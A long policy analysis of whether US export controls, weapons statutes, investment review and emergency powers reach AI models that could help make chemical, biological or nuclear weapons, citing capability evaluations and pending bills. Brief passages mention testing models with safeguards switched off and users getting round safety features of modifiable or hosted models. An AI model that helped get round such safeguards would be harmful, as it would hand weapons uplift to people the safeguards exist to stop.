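# Using Existing Export Control and Investment Screening Law Against AI-Enabled Weapons Risks

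## How weapons law works and where AI enters it

Governments try to stop the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with several bodies of law, most of them older than modern AI. Export controls restrict what people may send abroad. Treaties ban or limit whole classes of weapon, and national criminal statutes apply those bans to individuals. Other rules govern who may keep dangerous pathogens or nuclear material, and investment review lets officials block foreign takeovers of sensitive companies. The drafters of these laws had shipments, blueprints and laboratories in mind, and an AI model that can answer anyone's questions about growing a virus doesn't fit neatly into any of those categories.

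Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how far the old laws apply to such a program, the company that built it and the person using it. The disagreement already has practical consequences. In June 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, suspended access to two of them after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Most of the debate is about US law because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are US companies.

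### Four kinds of law

An export control requires a person to get government permission, called a licence, before sending a given item abroad. Officials usually start from a control list, which is a published list of items that need a licence. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that list entries describe items by technical specifications, and that the entries for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) have subcategories for related software and technology. Each entry on the US dual-use list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

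The United States has two main export control systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The State Department runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military items, including biological agents specifically modified for military purposes. Both systems cover information as well as objects. In the EAR, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the examples of proprietary information about producing Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of pandemic influenza or the toxin ricin. The equivalent term in the ITAR is "technical data".

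US law treats releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office has exported it to Canada.

Even an item that appears on no list can need a licence. Under a catch-all control, an exporter needs a licence for any item that it knows will serve a weapons programme. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. Another EAR rule forbids US persons anywhere in the world to provide, without authorisation, services that they know may assist the development of biological weapons.

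The largest gap in these controls is a deliberate exemption for public material. The EAR do not cover information or software that someone has made available to the public without restriction (the "published exclusion"), and the ITAR have a similar exemption for information in the public domain. A company's proprietary data and confidential test results generally do not qualify for either.

Licensing is slower than software development but often less burdensome than newcomers expect. Under the EAR, some biological technology can be exported without a licence to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items. The ITAR are stricter and require authorisation for nearly every transfer of technical data to a foreign person. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first licence from either agency can take a month or more, though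 both agencies can grant permissions that last several years. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil fines without proving that the violation was intentional.

Weapons treaties work differently, because they bind states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 require member governments to give up those weapons and to ban them in national law. A private chemist who makes a nerve agent breaks the criminal statute that implements the treaty, not the treaty itself. In the United States, Congress passed these statutes in 1990 for biological weapons and in 1998 for chemical weapons. Prosecutors enforcing them look much more at what a person did and knew than at whether an item is on an export list.

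Rules on dangerous materials apply earlier, before anyone has built or even planned a weapon. US laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program if they possess, use or transfer "select agents", which are listed high-risk pathogens and toxins. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis 2024) notes that this programme applies to everyone, whereas the other main US mechanisms for overseeing biological research cover only federally funded work. Nuclear law has an equivalent licensing system for materials, but it also restricts information in a way that has no close parallel in biology. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data", which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out alone.

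Foreign investment review is the last of the four. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary, examines foreign purchases of US businesses for national security risks. Since a 2018 reform, it has also examined some minority stakes in companies that hold critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block it.

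| US instrument | Who runs it | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | BIS, Commerce Department | Exports of dual-use goods, software and technology |
| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | State Department | Exports of military items and their technical data |
| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Justice Department | Making, acquiring, holding or transferring a weapon |
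| Select agent rules | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins |
| Atomic Energy Act | Energy Department; Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Restricted Data; nuclear materials |
| Foreign investment review | CFIUS | Foreign stakes in US businesses |

### Five points at which law could attach

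How a developer releases an AI model determines who can get its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet and receive output such as text or code, but never the weights.

A provider that hosts a model keeps control over its use and can block requests, close accounts and give some customers more access than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces one model under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control because, as *Towards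 Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) observed, people who can modify a model can also get round its safety features.

If a US company had a model that could give expert help with a toxin on a control list, the law could apply at five points to a weapons effort that used the model.

1. The weights leave the developer. The company might post them online, send them to a foreign customer or lose them to a thief. Export control is the obvious candidate, because a file of weights might count as software or as technology. SIPRI's Brockmann finds that many states are unclear about how to apply those categories to AI.
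2. A user gains access. With a hosted model the user receives a login and no copy of the weights, so it is uncertain whether anything has been exported at all.
3. The model gives an answer. If the output contains controlled technology and the reader is a foreign national, Bloomfield and colleagues think the answer could be a deemed export for which the developer or deployer is responsible. They add that a model trained only on public data can still combine it into something new, which the published exclusion might not cover.
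4. Someone acquires materials. Pathogen rules and checks on orders for synthetic DNA belong here. They work the same way whether the buyer learned what to order from a model, a textbook or a colleague.
5. Money buys a stake or know-how. A foreign investor might buy the whole company, or a small share that comes with a view of its technical secrets. This is the territory of CFIUS.

Not every case involves all five. A user can run an open-weight model entirely on private hardware, so no provider can refuse them an account or notice a worrying question. The law can then apply only to the release of the weights or to a later attempt to obtain materials.

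Developers may also differ from the company in the hypothetical. Biological design tools are AI systems trained on biological data that help scientists design proteins or other biological agents, and many come from universities and start-ups. Moulange and colleagues calculated that training one popular tool, RoseTTAFold, took four weeks on eight chips and cost about $10,000 in 2023 prices. They put the cost of training GPT-4, then the most capable language model, at about $63 million. A regulator can keep track of a handful of companies that spend that much, but far more academic groups can afford $10,000, and they customarily publish their models' weights.

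### Evidence on what AI adds

Concern about AI and CBRN weapons became much more concrete in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the US firm Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested whether drug-discovery software could be misused. Within six hours, the software generated about 40,000 candidate molecules that it scored as highly toxic. They included known nerve agents and new compounds with similar predicted toxicity. The toxicity scores were only predictions, and the team made none of the molecules. The experiment showed that design had become easy for people who already had the software and the training to use it, but it did not test how hard the molecules would be to produce.

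General-purpose chatbots became the main worry in 2025. Bloomfield and colleagues report that between June and August of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each disclosed that their leading models often outperformed human specialists in biology. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* of 17 July 2025 (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards), OpenAI treated the product as having "High" biological and chemical capability as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence for that level of risk. Anthropic also described its stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Claude Opus 4 as precautionary.

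By late 2026 the developers' language was firmer. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a novel one. OpenAI reached a comparable finding in November, determining that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities (quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

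Outside testing supports the claim about knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that a version of the model with some safeguards switched off scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, against a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures what the model knows. An ordinary user of the safeguarded product would get less of that knowledge. SecureBio saw mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

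Some people might also want the help. US intelligence analysts judged in their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models, by its own assessment, could support biological weapons development, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

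Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an account of an exercise from the same round of tests, in which Anthropic had participants use its November model on demanding research tasks, some about viruses that infect bacteria and some about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher threshold but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

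OpenAI's testers saw something similar. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous new ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed, and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). This matters for the law because control lists consist largely of agents that governments already know about. For now, the models are most useful for the weapons that the lists describe best, but a model that could reliably invent new agents would weaken any control that depends on naming them in advance.

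Making a weapon also takes more than knowing what to do. Batalis separates planning and design from physical execution, which involves obtaining materials, handling them and producing the agent. She notes that much of what a chatbot offers for planning was already available online or in a library. Moulange and colleagues wrote in 2023 that making and delivering a harmful agent involved significant technical difficulties, and they expected well-resourced, technically competent groups such as state programmes to be the first to misuse design tools. The newest evidence on laboratory work does not settle how much of that difficulty remains. An outside firm tested how much of a multi-week experiment on harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out unaided, but the laboratory was a simulation with advanced equipment, and OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result. If hands-on skill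 is still the main obstacle, controls on pathogens and DNA orders may prevent more harm than controls on what a model can explain.

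## The view that existing law already covers AI help with weapons

Soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, politicians and AI executives called for new controls on AI. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, replied that existing export rules would already make it difficult to use US models to help other countries develop weapons. It relied mainly on the catch-all controls in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These controls depend on what the buyer plans to do, whereas public debate tends to focus on lists of controlled items or of restricted foreign companies (the "Entity List").

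US officials created these rules in the early 1990s for widely available goods that could still help a weapons programme. A general-purpose AI model fits that description well because most of its uses are harmless but a few could be disastrous.

### The rules on weapons end uses

Section 744.4, BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, requires an exporter to get a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that someone will use the item to design, develop, produce or stockpile such weapons anywhere in the world. None of the usual licence exceptions apply, and BIS will refuse a licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon. If model weights count as software or technology, a company that sends them abroad could therefore need a licence even though no control list mentions them.

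The nuclear rule, section 744.2, covers work further from the finished weapon. *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a licence if the exporter knows that an item will contribute "directly or indirectly" to the listed activities, which begin with research on a nuclear explosive device. The list also includes work on reactors and fuel plants that are not under international safeguards, and on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants even if they are. The rule does not apply to exports to a list of exempt countries.

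Section 744.3 covers rockets and drones, including cruise missiles. According to the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its item will help build or operate one with a range of at least 300 kilometres in a country of missile concern. If the rocket or drone is meant to deliver a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, the exporter needs a licence whatever the range. This requirement applies worldwide, except to the official nuclear delivery programmes of NATO's recognised nuclear powers. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows its item will go into a rocket in a country of concern but can't find out the range or payload.

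None of these sections mentions radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so help with one seems to fall outside the catch-alls unless the project also involves a listed nuclear activity.

### Services by US persons

Sections 744.2 to 744.4 apply only when an item is exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another or transferred within a foreign country. Someone who uses a hosted model may never receive an item in any of these ways. CSET therefore relies heavily on section 744.6, which restricts what US persons do. The term includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the United States, so it covers both OpenAI and a French researcher working in San Francisco.

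The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* bars US persons from providing "support" for the development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. Similar bans cover nuclear explosives and missiles in certain countries, and military-intelligence work for countries including China and Russia. "Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such work. A company that answers a paying customer's questions through a hosted model is plausibly performing a service, and BIS wouldn't need to show that any software had crossed a border. The wording is so broad that some researchers fear it could cover their own safety tests.

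CSET argues that section 744.6 applies even when the software is foreign, open source or the product of fundamental research. An American consultant who used a free Chinese model to help a foreign laboratory develop a biological weapon would still need a licence, and BIS would refuse it. The regulation's definition of "support" strengthens this reading because it includes moving items "not subject to the EAR" between foreign countries. BIS (2024) counted some published information and software among such items in its October guidance to banks. Section 744.6 excludes published material only from its special rules on chip production, not from the weapons ban.

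CSET also thinks the rule avoids the constitutional problem of "prior restraint", in which the government makes people get permission before they speak. On this view, BIS is controlling the consultant's activity but not the information itself. That argument is convincing for a consultant with a known client and purpose, but less convincing for a chatbot answering a question, because the whole service consists of supplying information.

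In December 2022 Congress authorised BIS to go further and control US persons' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending section 744.6 to military and intelligence users more generally, but the text in force in August 2026 still went no further than military intelligence. CSET adds that the ITAR cover part of this gap. They require US persons to get authorisation before helping a foreign person develop or use a listed military item, even if the help comes from an AI tool that is itself uncontrolled.

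### When a company counts as knowing

BIS can fine a company without proving intent, but whether an unlisted item needs a licence usually depends on what the company knows. A company that doesn't know about the weapons use, and has heard nothing from BIS, generally needs no licence and so commits no violation.

The simplest form of knowledge is actual knowledge, as when a customer has said what it is building. BIS also defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, but the definition gives no percentage. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The "high probability" standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and also appears in US foreign-bribery law, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. In 2004 BIS proposed to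 add a "reasonable person" standard and replace "high probability", but the current definition keeps the old wording.

In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS tells companies to apply the test by first looking for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances in a transaction. Examples are a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a customer who is reluctant to discuss what the product is for. A company that sees no red flags can generally take the customer's word and has no duty to investigate.

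Once a red flag appears, the company must make inquiries and reassess everything it has learned. It can go ahead if there is an innocent explanation. If it still has doubts, it should drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. A company that proceeds without resolving the red flag risks a finding that it had knowledge.

Companies can't protect themselves by avoiding worrying information. BIS tells them not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use, and it usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. It can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, so it is important that worrying information reaches someone with the authority to act.

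### Letters that require a licence

An is-informed letter removes the need to prove what the company knew about the end use. Under sections 744.2 to 744.4, BIS can tell a person that a particular export needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to weapons work. The threshold for services under section 744.6 looks lower, since BIS can act if an activity "could involve" prohibited support. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give individual notice. The notice can be spoken at first, but a signed letter must follow within two working days.

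In industry guidance that July, BIS (2024) explained that each letter identifies the items or activities covered, how to apply for a licence and the policy BIS will use to judge applications. Ignoring a letter carries the same penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. BIS also sends "red flag" letters, which warn a company that a customer may already have diverted similar goods. These impose no new licence requirement, but a recipient that goes ahead without resolving the warning will find it very hard to claim ignorance.

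CSET gives the example of a foreign company that plans to pass a US-origin model to another firm overseas. If BIS saw a risk that the recipient would use the model to develop a missile, BIS could tell the company that it needed a licence, even if the model was not on any list. BIS would probably then deny the licence.

The Commerce Department has used this power "fairly regularly" to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which also treats the power as the probable basis for the June 2026 order to Anthropic. The letters often come before broader public restrictions. BIS can also give notice to everyone by amending the EAR. It did so in October 2022, when it required US persons to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in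 China, on the ground that such work could involve support for weapons of mass destruction.

CSET leaves open whether chips belonged under that authority. But the episode supports CSET's case, because BIS could in principle issue a similar notice about a class of AI services without waiting for Congress. BIS would first have to decide which services or customers were dangerous enough to name. Until then, providers would have only the ordinary knowledge test to follow.

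### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

BIS applied the catch-alls to AI training on 13 May 2025. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It named three activities that might need a licence:

- exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign data-centre operator, that will use them to train models for parties headquartered in those places;
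- transferring chips already abroad to that kind of training;
- providing support or services, as a US person, that may assist it.

The licence requirement applies when there is knowledge that the resulting model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. This condition is easy to miss because it appears in the sentence before the list, while the entries mention only knowledge of the training and the customer's headquarters. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such purposes, even if they had broken no US rule.

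The statement helps CSET's argument because BIS accepted a long chain of causes, from a chip to a training run to a model to a weapon. It created no new regulation, but Morrison Foerster, in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, expected the statement and the guidance issued alongside it to raise the standard of due diligence. The statement also deals with chips and with models trained for foreign parties, which is a different case from a US developer whose finished model answers a stranger's question.

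A newer rule relies on facts that are easier to prove. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The exporter doesn't have to know anything about weapons. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

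The same rule deleted the control-list entry for AI model weights. BIS had already stopped enforcing the wider regulation that contained it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reported. With the entry gone, the catch-all controls matter more for weights a developer keeps private.

### One firm and two kinds of customer

Suppose a US firm hosts a capable model and sells a business account to a foreign company that says it makes food packaging. A support engineer notices and reports that the customer's staff ask almost entirely about a toxin on the control list, and that the customer won't explain why. The mismatch between the customer's stated business and its questions is a red flag, as in the example of the bakery and the lasers, and so is its refusal to explain. The firm now has a duty to inquire, and it can't avoid that duty by not reading the engineer's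 report.

If the customer shows that it is developing a test for contaminated food, the catch-alls give the firm no reason to stop. If the customer gives no good explanation and the firm continues anyway, BIS could argue that the firm violated section 744.6 because it knew its service might assist a biological weapons programme. If the firm also sent the customer a copy of the model's weights, section 744.4 might apply too. If BIS had intelligence about the customer that the firm lacked, it could send an is-informed letter before the engineer noticed anything. CSET's case is strong for a named customer like this one.

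Now suppose the firm offers the same model to ten million people who sign up with only an email address. If, for illustration, one person in a million wants to build a weapon, the chance that at least one user does is above 99.99%, but the chance that any particular user does is 0.0001%. Whether the firm is aware of a "high probability" depends on which of these two probabilities is relevant.

The individual figure seems the better reading. BIS tells companies to look for abnormal circumstances in a transaction, and section 744.4 requires knowledge that someone will use the exported item for weapons. The government has a better argument under section 744.6, which requires only knowledge that a service "may assist" a weapons programme. But if "may" covered every remote possibility, search engines and telephone companies would need licences too, which BIS is very unlikely to intend.

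But if a safety filter flags one of those users' conversations and an employee reads it, the firm is in much the same position as it was with the packaging company. Anthropic was in that position with the scientists it reported blocking in September 2026.

The legal position is less clear if only software detects the warning. BIS's guidance covers what employees know and does not address an automated alert that nobody reads. A provider that switched off its filters to avoid such alerts would appear to be self-blinding. One that had never built filters might be safer, because the guidance forbids companies to cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business but imposes no general duty to look for it. The knowledge test could therefore expose a careful provider to more legal risk than a careless one.

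### Whether a published safety finding counts as knowledge

A prosecutor might try to use a developer's own test results, such as Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help make known weapons or OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6.2, as proof that the company knew.

On its own, the statement probably isn't enough. It shows what the model can do, but section 744.4 requires knowledge of what someone will do with it. A toolmaker may know that its lathes could help a missile programme without knowing that any given buyer has such a programme. Section 744.6 is looser, but the company must still know that its service may assist weapons work, and a capability test doesn't identify any such work.

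The finding would matter a great deal in a case about a suspicious customer, because the firm that published it couldn't easily argue that its answers were too trivial to help anyone. BIS could also cite it to support an is-informed letter, since "unacceptable risk" and "could involve" both concern what might happen. The firm could reply that its safeguards block most dangerous requests, so the public product offers less help than the underlying model. That reply would be weaker if the customer had bypassed those safeguards.

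BIS's guidance is of little help here. Only one of its 29 numbered red flags mentions AI models, and it concerns companies that provide computing power to train them. If BIS started treating published findings as knowledge, developers would have a reason to test or publish less. The rule against self-blinding would only partly prevent this, since a company that never runs a test has no results to suppress.

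### Where the export rules stop

CSET concedes that the rules don't apply to people who develop AI without knowledge, or notice from BIS, that their activities could support a weapons programme. The provider of a public chatbot has neither for most of its users. For those users, the catch-alls don't impose a general duty on the provider to test a model before release or to block dangerous answers.

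The rules also do not reach foreign persons abroad who use foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction. A chemist in a third country who downloads a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek may not deal with any US person or US-controlled item. The gap can extend to American models. If a US developer's open weights fall under the published exclusion, they are no longer "subject to the EAR", and a foreign person abroad could pass them to a weapons programme without violating section 744.4. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) agrees with CSET that unlisted US-origin items generally remain subject to end-use rules, but argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective.

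The remaining concession concerns conduct entirely within the United States that involves no foreign person. An American in Ohio who uses an American model to plan an attack there has exported nothing. Section 744.6 refers to weapons work in "any country or destination worldwide", which could be read to include Ohio, but CSET does not claim that the rule covers purely domestic cases. Prosecutors would have to charge that person under the criminal statutes on biological and chemical weapons.

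## The view that old statutes cannot replace an AI law

Many people who want a new AI statute begin by pointing out that the catch-all controls mostly don't cover providers of public chatbots. They accept that officials can use existing powers to stop a particular export or punish a particular person, but they don't think those powers can form a working system of oversight.

### A survey of existing powers

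In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. In it, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the US government could run a full licensing system for advanced AI without new legislation. Such a system would have to track and license both AI chips and the training of "frontier" models (the most capable ones), and license the release of those models. Their short answer was "no". They also thought that in the vast majority of cases the executive should not create so large a programme without Congress.

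The survey deliberately includes powers that officials are unlikely to use and some that would face serious challenges in court. It lists all the powers roughly in order of usefulness and estimates how likely the government is to use each one. The estimates are in words because percentages would suggest false confidence. The survey doesn't estimate the chance of a successful lawsuit, which would depend on the details of each measure.

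| Existing power | What it lets the government do | LawAI's 2024 estimate of its use for AI oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from companies; direct contracts and resources; subsidise industry | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Require licences for exports | Already in use; further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict transactions with a foreign element | Already in use; further use possible |
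| Federal funding conditions | Set safety terms for contractors and perhaps for grant recipients | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) powers | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices; study industries | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| CFIUS review | Examine foreign investments | Unlikely to be used directly |
| Atomic Energy Act | Ban disclosure of Restricted Data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
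| Weapons crimes and select agent rules | Punish weapons work; secure pathogens | Unlikely |

The laws written specifically for weapons come last in the survey, which was about licensing AI models in general. A statute that punishes people for knowingly building a weapon is poorly suited to licensing, but it could still be the best law for prosecuting the person who built the weapon. The low rating therefore doesn't contradict CSET's claim that existing rules already cover much deliberate help with weapons programmes.

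LawAI's forecast for export controls has held up well, given BIS's May 2025 statement on training and the June 2026 order to Anthropic. BIS added model weights to the control list in January 2025 but deleted that entry less than two years later. An agency doesn't need Congress's approval to drop a control it made by regulation, which is one reason to put the basic duties in a statute.

### The Defense Production Act

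Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to help the president direct industry for military needs. Congress has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" several times to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. LawAI put this act first in its survey.

Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden appears to have relied on it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report their training runs, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and their safety test results. Such reports could help with weapons risks because officials would learn what a model could do even if its developer published nothing.

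Critics objected that the act is about production and can't support restrictions. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing, since safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. BIS had already used section 705 in 2018 to study, among other things, what suppliers of the C-17 military aircraft spent on security. Bullock and colleagues were more troubled that the new duty had no end date, because the government had mostly used the section for one-off surveys. BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

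The forecast of further use was wrong, at least for these reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the reporting programme lost its basis without a court ruling. The act also lapses unless Congress renews it periodically, and the version in LawAI's survey was due to expire in September 2025.

Title I of the act looks stronger on paper. It lets the president require companies to prioritize certain contracts, and it lets him "allocate" materials, services and facilities. In theory, BIS could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety conditions. LawAI thought such an aggressive use was unlikely. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used Title I to increase production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies, which is very different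 from withholding a product.

### Laws written for other purposes

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is an extreme example of an old statute that lawyers would have to stretch to cover AI. In an emergency, it lets the president close or seize devices that emit radio waves within a certain frequency range and could serve as a navigation aid at more than five miles. Many computers might technically qualify, but a data centre that sends data through optical fibre might not. No president has used the power. Relying on it would make the legality of a shutdown depend on the hardware's radio emissions, which have nothing to do with whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

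The FTC's power to sue over unfair or deceptive practices is a better fit. The agency has used it against companies with poor data security, and most of those cases ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits. A few companies also had to delete models built with illegally collected data. LawAI suggests that similar settlements with AI developers could work as a stopgap. But the FTC would usually have to proceed one company at a time, and its job is to protect consumers, so it has not traditionally dealt with weapons.

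This lack of expertise affects other agencies too, because the power to demand test results is of little use without staff who can interpret them. The Defense Production Act helps somewhat by letting agencies hire outside the normal civil service rules and pay more. It also provides for a reserve of outside executives the government could call on in an emergency, but the reserve had no active units in 2024.

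Funding conditions avoid some of these problems because officials can write new terms specifically for AI. A federal contract could, for example, forbid a developer from publishing a sufficiently advanced model until reviewers judge it safe. Courts apply a lenient test to contract conditions, and LawAI expects them to uphold this kind. A developer could avoid the conditions by refusing federal money, but the government could then bar federal contractors from dealing with that developer. LawAI calls this step novel but thinks it would probably survive in court.

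Open-weight models are harder to regulate under existing law. In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025) points out that people can use open-source software without any transaction, so investment rules that depend on a transaction don't apply. Massey therefore recommends federal regulation of the models themselves.

### Emergency economic powers and the courts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most US economic sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

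Biden's 2023 order also relied on IEEPA. Under the order, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any deal that might let a customer train a model capable of malicious cyber activity. Bullock and colleagues think the government could go further and require a US developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. However, IEEPA exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether either exemption covers model weights.

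In February 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA, which President Trump had used to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. They noted that the statute lists many specific powers but never mentions tariffs or duties, and that no earlier president had found a power to raise revenue in it.

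Three of the six, led by Chief Justice Roberts, also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires the government to point to clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. These justices said the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. That statement did not have majority support, because the other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text.

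The ruling does limited damage to the case for using IEEPA on AI, because the act expressly allows the president to prohibit exports and to act through "licenses". A rule that required a licence before foreign customers could use a dangerous US model would have support in the text, unless one of the exemptions applied. A rule that required a licence for every frontier model, including those sold only to Americans, would have much weaker support. LawAI's forecast that the government "may" use the act again still looks reasonable.

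An earlier decision affects old statutes more generally. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the forty-year-old practice of judges accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If the FTC claimed, for example, that releasing a model with weak biological safeguards was an "unfair" practice, a court would give that reading less weight than it once might have.

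*Loper Bright* matters less for export controls. The decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted BIS's export-control work from that act's rules on judicial review. A company can still argue that BIS has exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but BIS has more room than most agencies to try a new reading of a statute, which helps CSET's side of the argument.

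### What three bills would add

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

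The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which members of both parties introduced in July, is the oldest. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties varied with the size of the developer and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. In the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the definition of "catastrophic risk" expressly covers a model's contribution to developing or releasing a CBRN weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

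Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It comes closest to the licensing system in LawAI's survey because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would have independent organisations check models.

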